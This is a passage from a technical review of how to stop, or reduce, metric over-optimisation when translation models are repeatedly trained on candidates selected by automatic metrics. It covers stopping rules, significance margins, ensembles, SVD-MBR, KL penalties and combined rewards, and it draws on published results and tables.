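- Patience: how many rounds in a row may show such a fall.
- Limit: the largest number of rounds to run in any case.

The procedure is then short:

1. Score the starting model with the signal. It is the best model so far.
2. Run one round and score the new model on the same data.
3. If the new score is higher than the best so far, the new model becomes the best, and the count of bad rounds returns to zero.
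4. If the new score is below the best by more than the margin, add one to the count.
5. When the count reaches the patience or the rounds reach the limit, stop and return the best model. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 4 compares each model with the best one rather than the previous one, to catch a slow decline made up of small falls. On WMT22, for example, BLEU fell by 0.4 points in round two and 0.7 in round three. Neither fall exceeds a margin of 1 point, but together they put round three 1.1 points below round one.

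The rule also returns an earlier model than the last one trained, because the developer has to run round three to find out that round two was better. The last round's computation therefore always produces a model that the developer discards, and greater patience adds more such rounds.

### Replaying the rule

Guttmann and colleagues published every score for every Czech–Ukrainian round, so readers can work out which model each signal would have selected. The table uses a margin of zero and a patience of one.

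| Signal watched | Model returned, FLORES-200 | Model returned, WMT22 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | round 1 | round 1 |
| chrF | round 2 | round 2 |
| BLEURT | round 2 | round 2 |
| UniTE | round 2 | round 2 |
| CometKiwi | no stop by round 3 | round 2 |
| COMET-22 | no stop by round 3 | no stop by round 3 |

A developer watching only COMET-22, or only CometKiwi on FLORES-200, would still have been training after round three. The CometKiwi result is unsurprising, since that metric was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22. The other signals give stopping points that differ by only one round.

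They disagree more on the English–German experiment. BLEU fell in the first round on three of the four test sets (from 42.2 to 41.7 on FLORES-200, for example), so the rule would have returned the starting model and rejected a round that raised COMET-22 on all four sets and BLEURT on three. On the fourth set, the medical WMT22 Medline, BLEU rose in both rounds and the rule would not have stopped. Because BLEU penalises harmless paraphrase, it is probably a poor choice as the only signal when the margin is zero. The choice of test set also mattered. With COMET-22 as the signal, the rule would have returned the round-one model on either of the general test sets but would not have stopped on Medline.

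The repeated MBR training in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* shows why a stopping rule might need a patience of more than one round. With direct preference optimisation, system-level agreement with human ratings (SPA) was 0.851 before training and 0.843, 0.860 and 0.849 after the first, second and third rounds. A rule with a patience of one would have stopped after the first round and returned the untrained model, while a patience of two would have let training continue and found the second-round model. The paper's third training method shows the same pattern, with SPA falling from 0.851 to 0.842 and then rising to 0.864. The dips may be noise, which a stopping rule also has to tolerate.

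### How large a fall should count

A margin of zero treats any fall as a reason to stop. If a round made no real difference, a noisy signal would still fall about half the time. A false alarm is even more likely if there are several signals and the rule is to stop when any one of them falls. Stopping then may do little harm, because the round made no real difference, but it could also prevent a useful round that would have come next.

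The usual check for noise is a paired bootstrap test, which redraws the test sentences many times, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. If the newer model scores lower in at least 95% of the draws, the fall is unlikely to be due to the choice of test sentences. The test is paired because it scores both models on the same sentences in every draw, so hard sentences don't count against only one of them.

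Guttmann and colleagues used this test to mark significant gains. A stopping rule needs it in the other direction, to mark significant falls.

Statistical significance alone isn't enough, though, because it depends on the size of the test set. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, scored three pairs of systems on samples of increasing size. The average gap between the systems' CometKiwi scores stayed about the same, while the p-value kept shrinking. With enough sentences, a fall too small for any reader to notice becomes significant. The rule therefore needs both a margin based on what people notice and a test to check that the measured fall is real.

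The same study offers a way to set the margin. The researchers had human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. For each size of gap in a metric's score, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps, counted how often the raters preferred the system that the metric scored higher, and fitted a curve to the results. The table applies their figures to the Czech–Ukrainian rounds, showing each metric's fall from its best round to round three, with all scores on a 100-point scale. The estimated agreement is interpolated from their published values.

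| Metric | Fall, FLORES-200 | Fall, WMT22 | Estimated agreement for the WMT22 fall | Gap needed for 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.5 | 1.1 | 66% | 2.34 |
| BLEURT | 0.10 | 0.63 | 69% | 1.07 |
| CometKiwi | none | 0.09 | 56% | 0.53 |
| chrF | 0.2 | 0.2 | 52% | 1.63 |

The falls in chrF and CometKiwi are almost no evidence on their own, because they correspond to agreement with the raters close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The gains from the first round are much stronger evidence. On WMT22 they correspond to about 86% agreement for BLEURT, 80% for chrF and 76% for BLEU.

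If the developer had set each margin at the gap that gives 60% agreement, only BLEU and BLEURT on WMT22 would have stopped the process by round three. With margins at 70%, none of the four metrics would have stopped it on either test set. So a developer who waits for a fall that people would probably notice must accept at least one more round of possible harm.

These percentages are rough because they come from ordinary pairs of systems. In a loop that selects with COMET-22, related metrics are biased upwards, so a fall in CometKiwi should count for more than its size suggests. A fall in BLEU may count for less, because selection by a learned metric encourages paraphrase. But Kocmi and colleagues found that BLEU is much more reliable for successive versions of one system, where a gain of 2 points matched the raters' preference about 90% of the time, than for unrelated systems, where it matched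 about 55% of the time. Successive rounds are versions of one system, though the versions in the study were probably not trained against a metric in this way.

Later data suggest larger margins. In the 2025 metrics findings, an 80% chance of a significant difference in human ratings required a gap of 1.7 points of COMET-22, compared with 0.56 for 80% agreement in the 2024 study. The 2025 gap is larger partly because raters can agree with the metric about which system is better without the difference in their ratings being significant. The 2025 texts were also harder and the segments longer. If human ratings exist for the language pair, a developer would do best to calibrate the margin on them.

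### Who has to prove what

A drawback of stopping only after a statistically significant fall is that the rounds continue longer when the test set is small, because fewer falls are then significant.

The developer can instead use a non-inferiority test, and continue only if the data rule out a fall larger than the margin. The process then stops if there are too few data to rule one out. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, used a two-sided version to check that a faster selection method did not change translation quality. They fixed the margins in advance, at 5% and 2% of the standard deviation of the segment scores, and called two methods equivalent only if the test ruled out a larger difference in either direction. A stopping rule needs only the half of the test that rules out a fall.

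The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the Czech–Ukrainian experiment, the first round produced three quarters of the rise in COMET-22. Stopping a round too early would therefore have lost little, which favours the stricter version.

### How many segments people would have to rate

Human ratings are the best signal, and the number needed follows from a standard formula. Let $\delta$ be the smallest fall in quality that matters and $s$ the standard deviation of the paired differences, that is, of the new model's MQM penalty minus the old model's on each segment. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of segments is

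$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $s = 5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this gives 784 segments, or 1,568 ratings, because raters have to score both models' translations. A half-point fall in quality equals one additional major error in every ten segments. It is also about a fifth of the average penalty that raters gave Gemini's greedy output in 2024.

Halving $\delta$ to 0.25 raises the number of segments needed to 3,136. With 400 segments per language pair, as in that 2024 study, and the same standard deviation, a fall must be at least 0.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The stricter rule, which requires ruling out a fall of 0.5 points, needs about 620 segments with a one-sided test if the two models are really equal.

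The value of 5 for $s$ is an assumption, and the true value may be lower for successive rounds. Where two models produce the same translation, the difference is zero and nobody needs to rate it. If many translations don't change from one round to the next, both $s$ and the number of ratings needed fall. Long documents require more ratings, because errors in neighbouring segments tend to occur together and each segment adds less new information.

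Testing after every round also increases the chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of giving at least one false positive. Testing each at 1% brings this back to about 5%, but raises the number of segments needed per test from 784 to almost 1,170. It would be cheaper to watch automatic metrics during the rounds and pay for one human comparison at the end, between the model the stopping rule returned and an earlier one.

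### Why one signal should stay in reserve

A second reason to save the human comparison for the end is that a signal becomes part of the optimisation once a developer uses it to decide which round to keep, even if no individual translation was selected with it.

Suppose several rounds produce models of equal quality and the developer keeps the one with the highest BLEURT score. That score is too high on average, just as it is for the best of $n$ candidates. If random error in the score has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the best of three models is overrated by 0.85 units on average and the best of ten by 1.54. If the error comes from a fault in BLEURT, the developer also keeps the model that benefits most from that fault.

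Choosing among three or four models involves far less selection than choosing one of 50 candidates for each of 8 million sentences, so applying the stopping rule once should introduce little bias. The bias grows when the developer also uses the held-out metric to set the learning rate, compare sampling methods and decide whether to restart from an earlier round. After a few months, the developer may have used the metric to make dozens of choices.

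Kocmi and colleagues advise against evaluating with the metric used for MBR selection or for filtering the training data. The same reasoning applies to the metric used to choose the round. A final check needs human evaluation of a sample or a metric that wasn't used in any earlier decision, preferably on sentences that weren't used either. In the Czech–Ukrainian experiment, FLORES-200 had already supplied the validation data for choosing checkpoints, and the decision to stop running further rounds seems to have relied on the same test scores that the paper reports. The best round's scores are therefore probably slightly too high, although the effect can't be large with so few rounds.

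### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The rules so far all need a second signal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that requires monitoring only the proxy, the imperfect reward that training maximises, and still guarantees that the true reward will not fall.

Their setting has a finite number of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its occupancy measure $\eta$ lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The true reward and the proxy can therefore be treated as directions in a space, and the angle $\theta$ between them measures how far they disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

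The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training first moves straight in the direction of the proxy, which also improves the true reward if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90 degrees. When training reaches a face, it has to move along it, and this can reduce the true reward even though the proxy still rises. The same can happen at each further face.

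Progress on the proxy also slows at each face, which is what the rule detects. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

Here $J$ is the expected proxy reward, and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise per unit of change in behaviour. The left side is the proxy's actual rate of increase. Once that rate drops below the threshold, at least one true reward within the angle $\theta$ would fall if training continued. If the rate declines throughout training, the policy at which the rule stops also has the highest worst-case true reward in the sequence.

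Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, but never fell with it. However, the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward is at risk, so it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

This rule would be hard to apply to translation. It needs an upper limit on $\theta$, and if the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as having no rule. The researchers suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. For COMET-22, those judgements would have to cover the kinds of translation that later rounds produce, and a developer doesn't have those translations at the start. A realistic limit might also be too large to be useful. As a loose analogy, a correlation of 0.5 between metric and quality corresponds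 to an angle of 60 degrees. The rule would then stop training once the metric rose at less than 87% of the fastest possible rate, which could well happen in the first round.

The occupancy measure is another obstacle, because a state in translation is the source sentence plus everything the model has written so far, and there are too many states to list. Karwowski and colleagues note that sampling can approximate the measure, but this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates. Finally, fine-tuning on selected translations may not follow the steady path that the optimality result assumes. This is the least serious problem, since an irregular path can make the rule stop at a poor point but doesn't break the guarantee against a fall.

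The underlying ratio might still be useful as a warning sign. COMET-22 rose by 1.31 points in the first round on WMT22 and by 0.11 in the third. If the third round changed nearly as many translations as the first, the model was changing its output a lot for very little gain, and some of those changes could be harmful. A developer could easily count the changed translations. Guttmann and colleagues did not report this count, and nobody appears to have tested the ratio as a stopping signal for translation.

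### Rules that stop sampling to save compute

Several recent papers on "early stopping" or "adaptive stopping" address how many candidates to generate for one sentence, not how many rounds to run.

QUIT, a method from Chen and colleagues, generates candidates eight at a time, up to 512, and records the best selection score after each batch. It stops sampling once that score has varied by no more than 0.001 over a set window, such as eight batches. With an eight-batch window, selection ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast for MBR and 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast for QE reranking, and most automatic scores stayed within the margins for equivalence. Nearly all the saving came from generating fewer candidates, because generating the full 512 took 53.5 seconds per segment, while MBR scoring took only 1.4.

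LAND, by Oostermeijer and Jones (2026), applies to QE reranking. According to Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026), it uses calibration examples to learn what score distributions to expect. It stops when the expected improvement from one more candidate falls below a threshold, which the developer adjusts to reach a chosen average number of candidates. *BEACON* (2025) describes a similar rule for language models in general. Jacobson and colleagues also include users' waiting time in the threshold, so their method is less likely to draw a second batch when the first was slow.

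All these methods monitor the score that drives the selection, so they can't detect drift. A translation that the metric overrates gets a high, stable score, which looks like a good reason to stop. Under QE reranking, the best score can't fall, because an additional candidate either beats the current best or leaves it in place. QUIT also defines the risk of stopping early as the absolute difference in quality between the translation it returns and the one it would have chosen from all 512 candidates, so an early translation that is better than the final one counts as just as large an error as one that is worse by the same amount.

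Some early translations do seem to be better. The table compares QE reranking with CometKiwi on the WMT24 test sets using all 512 candidates and using QUIT at its fastest reported setting, a window of four batches. GEMBA is a prompted language model that lists errors, and scores closer to zero are better. For MetricX, lower scores are better.

| Translation model | Candidates | CometKiwi (used to select) | chrF++ | xCOMET | MetricX | GEMBA |
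|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all 512 | 0.822 | 39.6 | 0.759 | 4.96 | −7.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | QUIT | 0.807 | 40.7 | 0.746 | 5.25 | −8.10 |
| TranslateGemma-12B | all 512 | 0.838 | 43.6 | 0.857 | 3.14 | −3.12 |
| TranslateGemma-12B | QUIT | 0.830 | 44.6 | 0.853 | 3.17 | −2.98 |
| Hy-MT2-30B | all 512 | 0.837 | 47.7 | 0.880 | 2.98 | −2.37 |
| Hy-MT2-30B | QUIT | 0.829 | 48.8 | 0.881 | 2.98 | −2.03 |

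For Hy-MT2, the extra candidates raised CometKiwi but improved none of the held-out scores, and GEMBA worsened by a third of a point. This looks like over-optimisation within a single pool, some of which QUIT happened to avoid. Qwen3, the weakest of the three models, did worse on three of the four held-out scores when sampling stopped early, as one would expect if its candidates differ more in real quality. On the harder WMT25 texts, the advantage of stopping early mostly disappeared. It still gave Hy-MT2 a better GEMBA score, but not a better xCOMET or MetricX score. All of these results come from automatic metrics, without human ratings.

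A settled score is also only a moderate guide to whether more sampling would help. QUIT's signal ranks sentences by the risk of stopping early. With quality measured by xCOMET, its rankings averaged 0.35 for MBR and 0.17 for QE reranking, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found the opposite order for a similar signal, which was among the better predictors of further gains for QE reranking but a weak one for MBR. They measured improvement in COMET-22 instead of the absolute change in xCOMET, which may explain the disagreement.

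A developer could combine the two kinds of rule by using QUIT or LAND to reduce the computation in each round and a held-out signal to decide how many rounds to run. QUIT would not fit the Czech–Ukrainian loop as it stands, because the loop gets its candidates from beam search. A wider beam can produce a different list instead of adding to the old one, so there is no growing pool to monitor.

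## Changing the selection so that it drifts less

Stopping early limits how often a metric's errors can feed back into the model, but every round that does run still selects for them. Several research groups have tried to change the selection or the training so that each round does less harm. (MintAdjust, the method from Pombal and colleagues, corrects the evaluation of selected translations and leaves the selection as it is.)

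### Averaging ranks from several metrics

In the study where selection by a single metric generally failed to improve Gemini's translations, Kovacs and colleagues also tried ensembles, which combine several metrics:

1. Score every candidate with every metric, using the other samples as pseudo-references where a metric needs them.
2. Rank the candidates separately by each metric.
3. Average each candidate's ranks and keep the candidate with the best average.

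Ranks put metrics with different ranges and directions, such as MetricX and COMET-22, on a common scale. They also limit the effect of one extremely high score, since a candidate can do no better than first place. But ranks ignore the size of the differences between scores. If a metric scores all the candidates almost equally, its ranking is mostly noise but counts as much as any other metric's.

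Suppose a model produces four candidates, and A is a polished translation that invents a detail:

| Candidate | COMET-22 rank | MetricX rank | chrF rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |

COMET-22 alone would select A, but the ensemble selects B. Adding metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose CometKiwi and xCOMET replace MetricX, and both rank the candidates exactly as COMET-22 does. A's average becomes 1.75 and B's becomes 2.00, so the ensemble selects A, despite its invented detail.

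The model of quality plus error shows how much difference this makes. If $K$ metrics have errors with the same variance $\sigma_E^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the error in their average score has variance

$$\sigma_E^2\,\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

However many metrics the developer adds, this never falls below $\rho\,\sigma_E^2$ when $\rho$ is positive. The table gives the gains from choosing among 50 candidates when quality and each metric's error both have a standard deviation of 1. (It averages scores rather than ranks, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

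| Metrics averaged | Correlation of errors | Score gain | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3.12 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.91 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.46 | 2.05 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.46 | 2.05 |

Two metrics with opposite errors do as well as five with independent ones, which is a reason to include a lexical metric. Its bias against paraphrase makes it hard to interpret as a check, but in an ensemble the same bias can offset a learned metric's tendency to overrate free wording.

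The human ratings are consistent with this. Raters scored the output of an ensemble that included lexical metrics significantly better than greedy decoding, which was generally not true of output selected with a single learned metric. This is the strongest evidence for any change to the selection, because people judged the result. But Kovacs and colleagues tried several ensembles, and the best of several results tends to look better than it would if the experiment were repeated.

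Building training data this way takes a lot of computation, because with 128 candidates each reference-based metric requires 16,384 scores per sentence. Kovacs and colleagues describe a faster two-step version, in which QE metrics first discard the weaker candidates and MBR then chooses among the rest. If the QE step keeps 32 of 128 candidates, one QE metric and one MBR metric together need 128 + 1,024 = 1,152 scores, about 7% of the 16,384. The two steps also complement each other, since the QE metric may remove a mistake that most of the samples share, and MBR can then reject an odd candidate that the QE metric overrated.

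An ensemble also uses up metrics that could have served as checks, so the developer may have to pay for human ratings sooner.

For a contest on translating specialised terms, Guttmann and colleagues used another method, Pareto-optimal decoding, to combine several QE metrics with a measure of term accuracy. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Their system translated more than 99% of the terms as required. In the four-candidate example, however, only D is not Pareto-optimal, because B beats it on all three metrics. A remains because it scores highest on COMET-22, so a further rule would be needed to reject it.

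All these experiments selected translations once. Nobody appears to have trained a model on an ensemble's choices and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the lexical metric, chrF, could become less useful because it compares candidates with the model's own samples. If those samples drift towards a certain style, chrF will start to give that style higher scores.

### Removing noise from the utility matrix

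*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* introduces SVD-MBR, which needs only one metric and simplifies MBR's matrix of scores before averaging the rows:

1. Standardise the matrix by subtracting its overall mean from every entry and dividing by its overall standard deviation. This doesn't change the ranking of the candidates.
2. Split the matrix into components by singular value decomposition. Each component is a simple pattern, one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and the components come in order of how much of the matrix they account for.
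3. Rebuild the matrix from the first $k$ components only, with $k$ between 1 and 3.
4. Average the rows of the rebuilt matrix and select the candidate with the highest average.

The researchers expect the leading components to reflect agreement among the samples and the rest to reflect the metric's noise. In their tests, the first component accounted for 76.5% of the variance with COMET as the utility and 48.4% with BLEU.

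They translated the WMT22 English–German test set with M2M100, a small multilingual model with 418 million parameters, and drew 256 candidates per sentence by epsilon sampling. They standardised each held-out metric's scores across the compared methods, then averaged the results across metrics. The table shows how this average changed relative to ordinary MBR, with 256 pseudo-references. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

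| Utility metric | One component | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +0.210* | +0.124* | +0.063 |
| BERTScore | +0.086* | +0.039* | +0.060* |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060* | +0.014 |
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |

BLEURT gives the clearest result, though the benefit shrinks as more components are added back. But a gain of 0.210 is about a fifth of the typical spread between the methods compared, and the raw changes are small. With one component, BLEU rose by 0.56 and chrF by 0.21, both out of 100, and COMET, CometKiwi and BERTScore each rose by less than 0.2, while BLEURT fell by 1.01. So SVD-MBR lost 14% of ordinary MBR's BLEURT improvement and recovered 41% of the BLEU that ordinary MBR had lost.

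When COMET was the utility and two components were used, COMET rose by 0.17, more than any held-out metric. The selection may have become slightly more accurate, but this result doesn't indicate less over-optimisation.

The paper gives an example of each outcome. For "My water heater is set pretty low", MBR with COMET selected a German sentence meaning that the water temperature is rather low, while SVD-MBR selected one that kept the idea of a setting. For a customer's question about paying "duties or customs", SVD-MBR with BLEU replaced a reasonable translation with one that asks about "Zölle oder Zölle" ("customs duties or customs duties"), and BLEU gave both versions the same score.

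A fault that affects every comparison should survive this treatment. To see why, let $V_k$ be the matrix whose columns are the first $k$ patterns across the pseudo-references. Rebuilding the matrix and averaging candidate $h$'s row gives the same result as a weighted average of its original standardised scores:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j} w_j\, u(h, r_j), \qquad w = V_k V_k^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. SVD-MBR therefore amounts to MBR in which some pseudo-references count for more than others. Now split each score, as before, into quality $Q(h)$, an error $B(h)$ that is the same for every pseudo-reference, and noise $N(h, r_j)$. The weighted average contains

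$$\Big(\sum_j w_j\Big)\,\big(Q(h) + B(h)\big) + \sum_j w_j\, N(h, r_j)$$

The weights multiply quality and the shared error by the same number, so they can't separate the two. They can only reduce noise, for instance by giving less weight to an unusual pseudo-reference. If COMET barely penalises a wrong year whichever pseudo-reference it uses, SVD-MBR will barely penalise it either.

Decomposing a 256 by 256 matrix adds on the order of 17 million elementary operations, which is little compared with running a neural metric 65,536 times. The researchers evaluated the results only with automatic metrics, so it is unknown whether readers would notice any improvement. They also tested SVD-MBR only for selecting output, not for producing training data over several rounds. If a model's samples came to share more mistakes over those rounds, the method would have less noise that it could remove.

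### Training the same metric several times

Two copies of a neural metric trained with different random seeds give slightly different scores, because their starting settings are partly random and their training data comes in a random order. In *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores of up to eight such copies of COMET during MBR selection.

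Their argument rests on an identity from the theory of ensembles. If the true quality of a translation is $q$, the copies' scores are $m_1, \dots, m_K$ and their average is $\bar{m}$, then

$$(q - \bar{m})^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (q - m_i)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (\bar{m} - m_i)^2$$

The error of the average equals the average error minus the disagreement among the copies. Suppose the true quality is 80. Two copies that give 70 and 90 are each wrong by 10 points, but their average is right. If both copies give 90, their average is also wrong by 10 points.

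Kamigaito and colleagues trained all eight copies on the same WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020, starting from the same type of pretrained encoder. They then selected among 64 candidates per sentence:

| Copies of COMET | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 86.0 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 86.1 | 87.6 |

With 64 pseudo-references, eight copies added 0.2 points for German and 0.1 for Russian on COMET's 100-point scale, but required eight times as much scoring. The idea added at most 0.4 points for summaries and image captions, with BERTScore as the metric.

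Even these gains are hard to interpret, because the evaluation used COMET-22, which has the same design as the copies. An error shared by all the copies would probably raise the COMET-22 score too. Combining copies trained with different seeds can cancel random errors from training, but not a preference that all the copies learned from the same raters or a weakness in the encoder, such as similar representations for different numbers. This corresponds to the case in the earlier table of five metrics with errors correlated at 0.9, where averaging hardly improves quality. Copies trained on different ratings or with different encoders should have less correlated errors, so combining them should help more.

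This experiment also covered a single selection. A copy kept out of the ensemble to monitor later rounds wouldn't be a good test, because it would share the other copies' faults.

### Keeping human translations in the training data

The remedies so far change which candidate is selected. Another approach is to accept an imperfect selection but limit how far training on it changes the model. The simplest way is to mix human translations into the training data, so that the model keeps learning from text that was not selected using the metric.

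Guttmann and colleagues could have kept a tenth of the human translations that they set aside during the loop. This would have required no new data and slightly less scoring. But human translations in large public corpora are often poor, so returning to them might have lost some of the first round's gain.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. The ordinary loss on human translations prevented the collapse into hotel reviews that Yan and colleagues had seen. Reinforced Self-Training also kept human translations in its pool, but raters still favoured a single Grow step. That is the closest thing to a test of this remedy over several rounds, but it is unfair because the metric's threshold controlled how many human translations stayed in the pool.

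Human translations can also guide the model while it translates. In *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*, Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues (2025) retrieved existing human translations for this purpose, fine-tuned the model on synthetic data and selected outputs with quality metrics. They report improvements at every stage. Raters gave this system the lowest score for English–Italian, so retrieval evidently didn't protect it in every language.

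### Penalising distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct restraint. Instead of maximising the metric's score $R$ alone, training can maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_\theta \,\Vert\, P_0\right)$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each translation a probability proportional to

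$$P_0(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

A translation that was unlikely at the start therefore needs a much higher score to become the most probable. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01, and the starting model's log-probability is 45 lower for a hotel review than for a real translation. The review needs a score 0.45 higher to become more probable, which is a lot for a metric that mostly runs from 0 to 1. But if a translation with the wrong year has a log-probability only 3 lower than the correct one, it needs a score only 0.03 higher. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing a collapse than at preventing small, plausible mistakes.

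Repetition weakens the penalty if each round uses the previous round's model as its new $P_0$. After three rounds, if each reaches its best solution, the exponent is $3R/\beta$, the same as after one round with a third of the penalty. The hotel review then needs an advantage of only 0.15, and after five rounds only 0.09. To limit the total drift, a developer should keep measuring distance from the original model. Attia and Fikri did not do this for the Aymara model that collapsed.

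The evidence that the penalty improves the final result is weak. Gao and colleagues found in experiments with reward models that it acted much like stopping early. It slowed the chatbot's movement away from its starting point, but did not give a better gold score at the same distance. They caution that this could depend on their training settings.

Recent translation work does little to settle the matter, although SSR-Zero did better without the penalty. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the penalty, but they did so to test whether it shortened the model's written reasoning, which collapsed into stock phrases either way. No one seems to have compared a fixed starting point with a moving one over several rounds of translation training.

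### Combining several rewards

When Ye and colleagues trained a model with COMET or CometKiwi as the only measure of quality, the metric's score rose but BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. When they instead used the sum of BLEU and COMET as the reward, with both calculated against references from parallel corpora, both scores rose during training.

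Unlike a lexical metric in an MBR ensemble, which compares the output with the model's latest samples, BLEU in this reward uses a fixed reference that can't drift along with the model. However, training maximises both scores, so a rise in both is weak evidence of better translation. The method also needs a reference for every training sentence, so it can't use untranslated text.

When rewards are added together, the one that varies most can dominate the sum. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 within a group of candidates and another, independent reward has a standard deviation of 5, their sum correlates at 0.98 with the second and only 0.20 with the first. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes rescaling each reward separately before combining them, so that each has a similar influence. A Llama model trained on English–Chinese translation with BLEURT and a second score, TRank, produced output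 in languages other than Chinese 68.7% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 5.6% of the time with rescaling.

Adding a heavy penalty for output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese worked better still, reducing the figure to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with rescaling. Rescaling makes the model less likely to exploit a fault in one reward, but a developer who knows about the fault should penalise it directly.

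Other systems include such checks from the start. *Mending the Holes* (2026) combines a QE metric with checks on the output language and on word alignment, which matches source words with words in the translation and so should expose missing or invented text. This combination needs no reference translations. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines xCOMET, a prompted judge and the share of key terms that match the reference, with a penalty for repetition. The developers added the penalty because models tended to repeat themselves late in training. Such a mixture can still miss a serious failure, as shown by the poor result of the related Shy-hunyuan-MT in Egyptian Arabic.

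The best evidence from human evaluation of a system with mixed rewards comes from TranslateGemma, a set of open translation models. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, Google Translate Research Team (2026) first fine-tuned Gemma 3 on human and synthetic translations. To make the synthetic ones, the team generated 128 translations of each source with Gemini 2.5 Flash and selected the best with a QE version of MetricX. The team then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards: a QE version of MetricX, a model that marks errors, chrF, a judge of naturalness and a general-purpose reward model.

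Professional raters compared the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, with the Gemma 3 model of the same size. These are their MQM penalties, so lower is better:

| Language pair | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 |
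| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

The penalty fell in seven pairs, hardly changed in the two that translate into German, and rose for Japanese–English. MetricX scores, measured on a different test set, improved in all 55 language pairs. The MetricX penalty for English–German fell by 27%, from 1.63 to 1.19, but human raters did not confirm this gain.

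The Japanese–English decline came from mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET penalises some errors too lightly, including wrong names. This makes the learned rewards a plausible cause, but the fine-tuning data could equally be responsible, because the team did not test the rewards separately.

chrF probably provided less of an anchor here than it appears to. The team calculated it against synthetic references, many of which MetricX had selected, and left the human translations from the two low-resource datasets out of the reinforcement learning. A developer who wants an independent restraint would have to use references that no metric in the reward had helped to choose.

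TranslateGemma went through one phase of reinforcement learning. The model changed through many small updates during that phase, so the rewards were exposed to a changing model, but this doesn't show what would happen if the team used the finished model to generate new training data and started again. *RIVAL* (2025) approaches that problem by alternating between training the reward model and training the translation model, so that the reward can adapt to new kinds of output. Among the simpler additions to a fixed metric, only the length and language filter used by He and colleagues has clear results over repeated selection.
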